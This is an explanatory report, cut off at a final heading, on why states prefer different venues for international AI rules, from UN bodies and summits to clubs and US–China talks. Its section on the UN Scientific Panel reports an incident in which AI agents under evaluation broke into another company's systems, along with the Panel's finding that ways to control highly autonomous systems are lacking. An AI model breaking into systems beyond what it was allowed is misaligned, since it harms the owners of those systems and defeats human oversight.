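# How National Position Shapes Where Countries Want International AI Rules Made

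## Where are international rules for AI made today?

International rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, agreements and pledges through which governments try to steer a technology that crosses borders easily. No single body makes them. Governments work on them at the United Nations, at a series of summits hosted by different countries, in groups of wealthy democracies, in a new organisation in Shanghai and in direct talks between the United States and China. They disagree about which of these venues should count. A venue here means a body, process or negotiation in which states agree on rules, binding or not. One explanation for the disagreement is national position, meaning a state's AI developers and computing power, the size of its market, its dependence on others and its influence in existing bodies. By this explanation, a government prefers the venue where its position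 gains it the most.

The sharpest disputes concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes so much specialised computing power that only a handful of organisations can do it, almost all of them in the United States and China. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, cited estimates that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. The Panel added that most other states, including many advanced economies, depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

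### Law, pledges, clubs and treaties

National law binds the people and companies within one state's reach, and that state's courts and regulators enforce it. It can still have effects abroad. The European Union's AI Act, for example, works like national law across 27 member states, and foreign developers that want European customers have to follow it.

A voluntary commitment is a declaration, code or pledge that creates no legal obligation. A government that ignores one risks little more than embarrassment. Most AI governance is voluntary. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the Panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, largely voluntary and mostly at company level.

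A club is a venue that admits only selected states, chosen for shared values, capability or alliance. People often confuse a venue's membership with the legal force of its rules, but the two are separate. The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, has issued a voluntary code for AI developers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. The UN General Assembly includes every UN member state, but its resolutions are only recommendations, except on the UN's internal affairs.

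A treaty becomes binding under international law in stages. Negotiators first agree on a text, which governments then sign. Signing commits a government not to undermine the treaty's purpose but does not yet bind it to the terms. Each state then ratifies the treaty under its own constitution; in the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force once it meets a threshold set in its text, and then binds only the states that ratified it.

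Negotiators decide which ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear technology, and it is still not in force because several of them have never ratified. For a treaty on frontier AI, a low threshold would bring rules into force quickly, but perhaps without the United States or China, the two countries that build the models, while requiring both to ratify would let either one keep the treaty from taking effect.

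### The venues side by side

| Venue | Host or lead | Who may join | What it can adopt | Can it bind states? | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly, with two new co-chairs each year | All UN members and observers; accredited companies, NGOs and academics | A co-chairs' summary; for 2027, "common understandings" | No | The United States, in 2026 |
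| UN Scientific Panel | UN General Assembly appoints it | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Scientific reports without policy prescriptions | No | Governments, by design |
| AI summits | A different host country each time | States, companies and researchers that the host invites | Voluntary declarations | No | Varies: China in Seoul's ministerial text, the US and UK in Paris's |
| OECD | Member states, with a secretariat in Paris | Members, mostly rich democracies; others may adhere to its AI Principles | Recommendations and, in principle, binding decisions | Possible, but its AI Principles do not | China and India are not members |
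| G7 | Rotating presidency | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US; the EU attends | Voluntary principles and codes | No | Every other state |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states, in Strasbourg | Members; other states may also join its AI convention | Treaties | Yes, the states that ratify | China, India and the Gulf states took no part in the drafting |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China, in Shanghai | States that join the organisation | Cooperation among its members | Only through agreements that members ratify | The United States |
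| US–China talks | The two governments | Nobody else | Anything from a joint statement to a treaty | Only if both choose a treaty | Every other state |

The Council of Europe is the only venue in the table with a treaty on AI, and that treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than frontier models. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) wrote its AI Principles in 2019, and the G7 added a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems in 2023 under its Hiroshima AI Process. Both are voluntary. US–China talks are the narrowest venue, but the two countries are home to nearly all frontier developers. Their governments held a first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

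### The summits

The first AI summit was about the risks of frontier models. In November 2023 the British government invited ministers and AI companies to Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced two texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the shorter one, and ministers from the EU and 27 countries, but not China, endorsed the longer one. Sixteen companies also made their own safety pledges.

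The Paris summit in February 2025 widened the agenda to public-interest AI, jobs and the environment. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed its statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to. When India released the declaration from the February 2026 summit in Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations had endorsed it. Published totals for the same summit can differ by a few because some include organisations and some governments endorse late. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

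The number of countries endorsing these texts tripled in a little over two years. Over the same period, the texts shifted from frontier risk towards development and access, which are easier to agree on, and the hosts invited more governments. The counts alone are not enough to separate the effects of these two changes. A state can endorse all of these texts without taking on any obligation.

### How many states had no part

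Delhi, the widest of the summits, still covered fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. The usual figure for states outside AI rule-making, from the earlier *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), is starker, with 118 states having taken part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives. The report is by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that the UN convened in October 2023.

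The seven were the 2019 OECD principles, the 2019 G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of mostly wealthy states), a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and the ministerial text from Seoul. A state counted as a party if it had endorsed the text or, for the convention, had joined the drafting group. Belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough.

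Only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven initiatives, which is nearly automatic because no other state could have joined the G7's statement. Another 21 states had joined just one initiative. All 29 states in the UN's Western group had joined at least one, while 25 of 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 48 of 54 in Africa had joined none.

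The experts left out UN texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Had they counted those, hardly any state would have scored zero. The figure of 118 therefore measures exclusion from venues outside the UN, which a UN body had some interest in making visible. It is also out of date. Only 75 states had joined at least one of the seven, but 86 countries endorsed the Delhi text, so roughly ten or more of the 118 must have signed up to something since. The basic complaint about the clubs still holds, because most African and Asian governments had no hand in the documents that others were citing.

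### The UN's answer

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy annexed to a broader text, the Pact for the Future. In it, governments decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Settling the details took eleven more months. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly set up both bodies by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

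Governments gave the bodies less than the advisory experts had asked for. The experts wanted a policy dialogue twice a year in which states could also share serious AI incidents. The resolution provides for one meeting a year, lasting at most two days and held alongside other UN conferences, and gives the dialogue no role in sharing incidents. It also limits both bodies to non-military AI, so the Panel's members left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

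The Panel resembles the UN's climate panel in purpose but is much smaller. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write one annual report, plus briefs on particular topics as they see fit. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments which rules or venue to choose. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The General Assembly appointed the final 40 in February 2026, in a recorded vote. The United States, China and Germany have two members each and 34 other countries have one, so the distribution of seats has almost no relation to which countries build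 frontier AI.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue. Besides the figures on concentration, the Panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is little evidence on whether existing governance instruments work in practice. It also warned that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence arrives. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had not explained how it understands, secures or demonstrates its independence. The criticism is fair, because Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests but does not set out what should happen when a conflict comes to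 light.

The Panel has since moved faster than its annual schedule. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a first brief on 21 September, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel's experts suggested that AI safety may no longer be a matter for company management alone and may now affect the collective security of states. Because the Panel is non-prescriptive, this is about as close as it can come to arguing for a treaty. A second brief, on how countries can build AI capacity, followed in November. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel concluded that developing frontier models is only one of several ways to do so.

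### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Their official summary lists delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by international lawyers for EJIL: Talk!, gives 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, a figure taken from the UN's website. The co-chairs' count is safer to use, but on either count this was the broadest meeting governments had held on AI rules.

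In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) described the United States as outside the Dialogue or at its edge. They argued that multilateralism cannot be meaningful if it entirely bypasses a country whose policies shape those of so many others. Two months later, in a speech to the General Assembly, President Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI.

The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions since January, so participants' priorities were clear before they arrived. The ITU noted that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking fits the makeup of the meeting, where nearly every delegation came from a country that buys its AI from abroad. However, it is weak evidence about any single government, because the ITU published rankings by type of participant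 and not by country.

The statements in Geneva also divided over human rights. The EJIL: Talk! analysis found no reference to human rights in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, or in the statements of Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all invoked international human rights law. Since Japan was among those that left human rights out, the split was not simply between rich and poor countries. The analysis also found little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. According to the analysis, universal access to the technology was the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

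The two co-chairs published their summary on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw convergence on four points: AI holds promise for development, provided that countries gain capacity and not just access; divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, and children's in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to any of these in principle. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs' admission that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which includes the question of which body should make the rules. The summary is also weaker than even a voluntary declaration, because no state has to endorse it.

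Some participants left with more modest plans. Chatham House reports a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives through shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Costa Rica suggested reaching a minimum version by 2027. Middle powers and small states can do this technical work without the two leading powers, but it cannot bind either of them.

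The Dialogue's next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, and the Panel's next annual report will feed into it. Resolution 79/325 gives these co-chairs a harder job than their predecessors had, because they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Any understandings they reach will only feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, where both the Panel and the Dialogue also come up for decision. The next UN Secretary-General cannot abolish the Dialogue alone, as Chatham House points out, because the General Assembly created it, but the Assembly can let it lapse.

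## Why would a country's position decide which venue it prefers?

Venues differ in who votes, which ministries send delegates, what other issues are open to bargaining and what happens to a government that breaks the rules, so a state that would lose in one venue may win in another. Governments fought over where to negotiate long before AI, and political scientists and international lawyers have studied how states choose, mostly in trade, environmental and arms negotiations. Their theories overlap and in places contradict each other, but together they give good reasons to expect a state's standing in AI to shape the venue it prefers, along with some reasons for doubt.

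### Choosing among existing venues

Forum shopping means choosing the available venue most likely to give a state the result it wants. Trade disputes are a clear example, because a government can often file a complaint either at the World Trade Organization (WTO) or under a regional agreement. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argued that complainants consider more than the current case. Each ruling sets a precedent among the members of the body that issued it, so a complainant considers where a precedent would help it sue other countries later and where it would help other countries sue it.

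Busch's two cases come from North America in the 1990s. The United States challenged Canada's restrictions on foreign magazines at the WTO, where a win would help it against every other member that protects its publishers. Mexico challenged American duties on its brooms under the North American Free Trade Agreement, so the ruling concerned only three countries. A government that may someday want to impose such duties has reason to prefer a ruling that applies to fewer countries.

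Wording carries over from one AI text to the next, much as legal precedent does, although no court yet hears disputes between states over AI rules. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define an AI system much as the OECD does. This gives a government outside the OECD a reason to press for its own wording in other venues before others settle the vocabulary.

States have more opportunity to shop for a venue when there are more venues to choose from. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, used the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions on one issue, none of which ranks above the others. They studied the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and the genes in them, which anyone could take and use for most of history. Biotechnology made these resources more valuable in the 1970s and 1980s, and governments came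 to dispute their ownership across five sets of international agreements.

Developing countries outnumbered developed ones, so they took the issue of plant genetic resources to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which is open to all states. In 1983 its members declared these resources, including varieties that companies had bred, the common heritage of mankind. The United States had seed and drug companies and a market that other countries wanted to sell into. It took the issue to the trade talks that created the WTO, where it could tie access to that market to stronger patents. Developing countries then used the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity to seek what they could not get in the trade talks, and secured language on sharing the benefits of using genetic resources. The convention and the WTO have broadly the same members, yet their rules partly conflict.

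Each side chose a venue where it had bargaining power. For most governments, the main asset in AI diplomacy is a vote in the General Assembly, where Tuvalu's vote counts as much as America's. The United States has models, chips and the companies that make them, which give it the most influence in venues that don't hold votes.

Forum shopping does not always produce clear rules. In the trade talks, negotiators disagreed about plants but could not let that hold up a deal covering everything else. They required members to protect plant varieties with either patents or an effective system of their own, and left the rest to a review four years later. Raustiala and Victor saw a pattern in which negotiators under a public deadline reached broad agreements that hid their differences, while specialised bodies such as the FAO agreed quickly when their members shared an interest and otherwise did nothing.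 The UN's Global Dialogue has until 2027 to produce its "common understandings", so they will most likely be vague.

### Who gains from having many venues

In *The Empire's New Clothes*, Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue that the clutter of venues is partly deliberate and mostly helps powerful states. They write that these states, above all the United States, prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, negotiate in one-off or infrequent meetings, deny independent power to international officials and judges, and move to another venue, or threaten to, when the current one becomes too responsive to weaker states.

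A country's power shapes which venue it prefers because the venue affects how easily weak states can trade votes. Weak states are numerous and want different things. Small factions in a national parliament get round this problem by trading support, with one backing another's road in return for help with its harbour. That works only where a single body decides many issues. If each issue has its own treaty, weak states have little to trade, while a powerful state can still walk out of any one of them. Benvenisti and Downs traced powerful states' preference for separate bodies back to the founding of the UN. The Charter called for the Economic and Social Council, where every region has seats, to coordinate specialised agencies such as the International Monetary Fund. The great powers did nothing to make this coordination happen and let the overlaps between agencies grow.

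The AI summits, whose hosts and guest lists change, fit this description fairly well, although Britain, not the United States, started them.

The dispute over plants does not fit well with Benvenisti and Downs's argument, because there the most powerful state chose the broadest bargain on offer. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, noted the same move for intellectual property in general. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, was the obvious venue, but the countries that generate most patents took the issue to the WTO, which had better means of enforcement. The WTO's breadth did not deter them. Powerful states seem instead to avoid venues where votes count for more than markets and technology. If that is right, we would expect the United States to resist AI rules made at the UN, but it could still accept a wide bargain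 in which other states agreed to comply in exchange for chips.

### Founding a new body

A state that dislikes every existing venue can create another, a strategy known as rival institution-building. In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) explain when this is likely. They consider a coalition that is unhappy with a body's policy and cannot change it from inside. If the coalition has no alternative, the body carries on as before. If there is an alternative and the other members believe the coalition would use it, the body usually gives way. A rival becomes likely when the other members doubt that the coalition would act, or when members with a veto block the change regardless.

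For example, Germany, with Danish and Spanish support, thought the International Energy Agency (IEA) too attached to fossil fuels to lead on renewables. In January 2009, 75 states signed up to a new International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in Bonn, despite resistance from the United States and the IEA's secretariat. Four years later IRENA had well over 100 signatories, including the United States and all but two of the IEA's other members. The IEA also became more positive about renewables, so the founders changed the existing agency as well as creating a new one.

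Founding an international body takes money and diplomatic influence. Morse and Keohane thought that a coalition of weak states could often mount only a symbolic challenge, though such challenges can shift opinion over the years. On AI, China is the obvious candidate to found a rival body, because it has the resources and no seat in the OECD or the G7. A small state that also objects to being left out would have to join a body founded by others.

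### Size, scope and control

Koremenos and colleagues assumed that states design institutions to further their goals, and drew several conjectures from this. The more a member stands to gain by breaking the rules, the smaller the group should be, because a small group can shut a cheat out of the benefits. When states disagree over how to divide the gains, bringing in more members and issues should help, because a government that loses on one point can then win on another. They give the example of environmental agreements in which poorer states, less interested in the environment itself, received help with development and technology.

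Frontier AI raises both the problem of cheating and the problem of dividing gains, and each favours a different size of venue. Restraint invites cheating, because a developer that secretly keeps training while its rival pauses could gain a decisive lead, and this favours a very small group. Access to the technology is a problem of dividing gains, and most states with a claim to it have no frontier developer, which favours a body open to all. A single universal treaty would have to both prevent cheating and divide the gains.

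Control over the institution matters too. Koremenos and colleagues expected the states that contribute most to an institution to demand the most say in it, and other states to agree to keep those contributors in, as the UN's founders did with the permanent members of the Security Council. A universal AI body could attract the leading developers' governments on similar terms, though most other states would resent giving them that much control. All of this is conjecture about what states agree on together, and a government's opening preference may differ from the final compromise.

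The American political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that a few governments with large economies largely decide which global rules take hold, because control of a big market lets them make foreign companies follow their rules. According to the summary of his case in Cato Unbound's *How Global Should Government Be*, coordination among these powers may be enough to make everyone else follow. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Drezner distinguished four outcomes.

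| | Great powers agree with each other | Great powers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Other states mostly go along | Harmonised standards: one set of rules | Rival standards: each power recruits followers for its own rules |
| Other states object | Club standards: the powers write rules among themselves and press others to follow | Sham standards: many states sign a text that nobody enforces |

The usual example of rival standards is genetically modified food, with the United States and the EU on opposite sides. Drezner also allowed in Cato Unbound (2007) that the costs of adjusting to shared rules can be so high that "noncooperation is the best outcome for all concerned".

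Drezner's great powers were the United States and the EU. A review in Ethics & International Affairs (2007) found it reassuring that there were only two, since they would probably converge or, at worst, keep a few rival standards. China's rise removes much of that reassurance. The EU still counts as a great power in AI by market size, but by frontier developers it is mainly a large customer. Binding limits on frontier AI fall into Drezner's "sham" category because the United States and China disagree with each other and many other states want things neither will give.

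In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) used a simpler grid to sort individual governments by how vulnerable each state was to pollution and how much it would cost that state to cut its own. They applied it to the ozone layer and to acid rain in Europe. Pushers, which want strict rules, are highly vulnerable and face low costs. Intermediates are highly vulnerable but face high costs, bystanders have low vulnerability and low costs, and draggers have low vulnerability and high costs. For AI, vulnerability means the harm that other countries' systems could do, and the cost is that of restraining one's own developers. The grid concerns how strict a state wants the rules to be, but it would also explain venue preferences if pushers look for venues that can make binding rules and draggers look for venues that cannot.

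### An illustrative model

A short formula puts the pieces together. The numbers below are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

**Value of a venue = P × (B − C + A)**

P is the chance that the venue yields rules that developers obey. B is what the state gains from other states' restraint, C is what it loses from its own restraint, and A is the access to technology that it gains. If states reach no agreement, there are no rules and each state gets 0, which is its outside option.

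| State | Venue | P | B | C | A | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Treaty open to all | 0.1 | 40 | 70 | 0 | −3 |
| Leading state | Deal with its rival | 0.3 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| State without developers | Treaty open to all | 0.1 | 30 | 5 | 50 | 7.5 |
| State without developers | Deal between the leaders | 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The same state, if access is worth only 20 | Treaty open to all | 0.1 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 4.5 |

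The leading state gains 40 from either venue, because its rival is the only other country whose restraint matters much to it. The universal treaty costs it more, since nearly two hundred governments can add demands that two would not. A better-functioning treaty would be even worse for the leading state, with the value falling from −3 to −9 when P rises to 0.3. Strengthening the UN would therefore not win over a leading state unless reformers also brought the treaty's cost to that state below 40.

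The state without developers gives up almost nothing under either arrangement. A deal between the leaders gives it some protection but no technology. It prefers the treaty if the promised access is worth more than 35, and otherwise prefers the leaders' deal. So a lack of developers is not enough to make a government want a universal treaty. A rich state that can buy its chips directly gains little from access through the UN, and a poor one may doubt that the access will ever arrive.

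Under the formula, a voluntary declaration is worth signing even if it has only a tiny chance of influencing developers, because signing has almost no downside for the state. A state's willingness to sign one is therefore weak evidence of where it wants binding rules made.

Two of the formula's simplifications matter. The first is that it subtracts the burden of restraint only if the rules work. But an honest government may restrain its developers while its rival cheats. If the leading state loses 30 in every case and gains 40 only when the rules hold, the deal with its rival is worth 0.3 × 40 − 30 = −18, and the state would want no deal unless P rose above 0.75. Whether even the narrowest venue is attractive therefore depends on verification, meaning ways to check that the parties keep an agreement.

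The model also leaves out change over time. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) models a trade system in which the leading country sets the terms and the lead passes from one country to another. In that system, only a dominant country can establish rules, but later, weaker leaders may uphold them because they expect to lose the lead. By the same logic, a government that thought its advantage in AI was about to vanish should value rules more than the figures above imply, while one that expected to pull further ahead would see little point in them.

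### Is frontier AI a security contest instead?

All these theories assume that states want some kind of agreement and differ over which. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) argued that states do not want agreement on the most consequential systems. Max separated commercial AI from state-grade systems, which governments build for military and intelligence purposes. Overlapping standards bodies, regulators and company codes govern commercial AI, so the idea of a regime complex fits it reasonably well. State-grade AI belongs to opposed blocs, such as NATO and the Chinese military, that share no norms, hide their capabilities and cannot check on each other. These blocs therefore have no common regime in which to choose between venues.

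States have competed over venues even on security issues. In 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on American intelligence, stopped a North Korean vessel and found missiles on board, but there was no lawful basis for seizing them. The United States could not easily change the law of the sea because its Senate had never ratified the convention governing it. In 2003 it started the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten partners, an informal arrangement for intercepting such cargoes within existing law. By November 2012 more than 100 states had joined, though China, India, Brazil and South Africa had not. In the 1990s, states that found the existing rules on landmines too weak negotiated a separate ban, which took effect in under two years. The United States, China and Russia opposed it.

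Morse and Keohane used both cases to show that countries often contest national security issues through multilateral bodies. Neither case closely matches frontier AI. The interception scheme restrained other people's weapons, and the landmine ban bound countries that were willing to give theirs up. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would bind few of the important AI companies. Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer precedent. The two powers were hostile and shared no ideology, but they signed binding bilateral limits on their missiles, and each could count most of the other's launchers by satellite.

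Max acknowledged that the line he draws between the two kinds of AI is also political. The American export controls of October 2022 turned advanced chips from an ordinary commercial good into a matter of national security. Governments can try to move an issue across that line to take it out of a venue they dislike. This is also forum shopping, so a country's position may influence whether it treats an issue as a security matter, even though security is also a rival explanation for its choice of venue.

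The evidence for two separate spheres is thin. Max relied on a 2020 study which found that trade and energy links between the EU and Russia had survived years of strategic hostility. Much of that trade ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the separation was less durable than the study suggested. The objection still partly holds for military systems, which the UN's new bodies may not discuss. For these systems, theories of venue choice predict little beyond the leading powers either talking to each other or not talking at all.

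### Do ideas and governments make the interests?

Officials have to estimate their state's B and C, and their estimates depend on what they believe about AI, which ministry they work for and who won the last election.

In the plant negotiations, environment ministries dominated the biodiversity talks and opened a wide discussion of sharing wealth, while trade ministers of the same governments had barely begun to review the patent rules that their colleagues objected to. A country such as Germany or Brazil may therefore want different things in different venues, and choosing the venue partly means choosing the ministry. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, adds that lobby groups also try to steer negotiations to the venue with the most favourable rules. In AI, a few companies hold most of the expertise, so a government's view of its own costs may come largely from them.

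Shared language shapes interests as well. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found three recurring ideas in the texts that international bodies had agreed on: AI opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both promise and danger. Governments that accept these ideas find it hard to stay out of negotiations, whatever they have at stake. Natorski nevertheless concluded that states, rather than companies or civil society, still make the decisions. Koremenos and colleagues similarly told scholars who stress norms that institutions do spread ideas, but that states create those institutions deliberately.

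National position does not easily explain shifts that follow a change of government. Britain and the United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but fifteen months later both refused to sign the Paris statement. The texts differed, but both countries had also changed governments in between. Their places in the AI industry were much the same, and position changes too slowly to explain such a quick reversal.

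The model suggests that the two explanations fit together, because beliefs decide whether the leading state wants an agreement and position decides where it would seek one. Suppose a new government in the leading state thinks the danger from its rival's AI is only half as serious, so that B falls from 40 to 20. The deal with the rival is then worth 0.3 × (20 − 30) = −3, and the government wants no rules. If the government is instead alarmed and puts B at 80, the universal treaty has a positive value of 1, but the deal is worth 15. With these costs and chances, the treaty is not the best option at any value of B. This result depends on the invented costs, and a government that expected a universal treaty to have low costs would rank the venues differently.

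Researchers who infer a state's interests from its behaviour can explain any vote after the fact, because some weighting of interests will always fit. They can avoid this only by deriving their predictions from facts that others can check independently, such as a country's AI developers, computing power, market size and international memberships, and by stating in advance what behaviour would count against those predictions.

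### What the theory predicts for five actors

| Actor | Position | Type in the 1994 grid | Predicted preference | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most frontier developers and computing power; strong in clubs, one vote among 193 at the UN | Dragger towards a universal treaty, intermediate towards China | National law and clubs it leads; direct talks with China for any limits on frontier AI | Support for a binding treaty open to all |
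| China | Second in developers, short of the best chips; outside the G7 and OECD, with many friends at the UN | Intermediate | UN venues and a body of its own; direct talks with the United States on frontier limits | Seeking entry to Western clubs, or accepting UN inspection of its developers |
| European Union | Large market, few frontier developers; at home in the Council of Europe and OECD | Pusher | Binding law at home, then treaties that spread it | Choosing a voluntary text where a binding one is on offer |
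| India | Large market, few frontier developers but hopes of more; outside the G7 and OECD | Bystander, with rising costs of restraint | Broad venues that it can host or lead; voluntary commitments and access to computing power | Ratifying a treaty that limits AI development |
| Gulf states | Capital and energy for data centres; dependence on American chips; few votes | Dragger on binding limits | Direct deals with suppliers, and membership of many non-binding venues | Joining a binding venue that their chip supplier opposes |

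The types are judgements, and some are less certain than others. The prediction for the United States is the firmest because almost every theory here leads to it. China's is more complicated because China is weak in the clubs, strong at the UN and one of only two states that could make a frontier deal work. It therefore has reason to use several venues at once, so a single unexpected signature would not refute the prediction. India could move from bystander to dragger within a few years if its own developers caught up. The Gulf states are the hardest to classify because the terms on which they get chips are partly political and their supplier can change them.

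The most informative cases are those where position and shared values predict different choices of venue. As wealthy democracies and long-standing allies, the United States and the EU would prefer the same venue if values decided the matter, but their positions should lead them to disagree over binding law. India is a democracy with a border dispute and a wider rivalry with China, yet its position should often put it closer to China than to Europe on treaties that would limit AI development.

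## Why does the United States reject global AI rules?

The United States has most of the frontier AI developers and computing power, and since January 2025 no government has argued harder against making AI rules at the UN. National position explains this stance more easily than any other country's, but it doesn't easily explain earlier US policy. From 2019 to 2024, with a similar lead, the United States helped produce several of the international texts that other governments still cite.

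### From Paris to Shenzhen

The first statement of the new policy was fairly mild. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, according to excerpts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that he still wanted international regulatory regimes, provided that they fostered AI and did not strangle it. His main target was Europe. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation.

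The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, as did Britain, but their complaints were almost opposite. The United States thought the summit was heading towards too much regulation, while Britain thought the text was too thin. A spokesman for the British prime minister said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*). A missing signature is therefore poor evidence of where a government wants rules made.

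The United States took a harder line in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the UN Security Council. He rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). A month earlier, the United States had let the General Assembly create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote. The think tank CSIS found in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that the United States was the only country pushing back. In October, American diplomats called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" in their *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) to the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

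At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios dropped the qualification about central control and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still went on to endorse the summit's voluntary declaration.

In June, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* reported a talk in which Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He also said it was discussing cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes with other countries, but had not yet decided anything. This refusal is narrower than the one in Delhi. Washington might coordinate with chosen partners on particular harms, but it will not accept a standing body with authority over AI in general.

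By September the United States was trying to stop others from creating a global body to govern AI. It holds the 2026 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, and a White House official said it would ask members not to set up any new AI governance institutions. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but national governments cite its language when they act at home (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust. G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

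President Trump repeated the policy in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control at the same talks.

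### The reasons Washington gives

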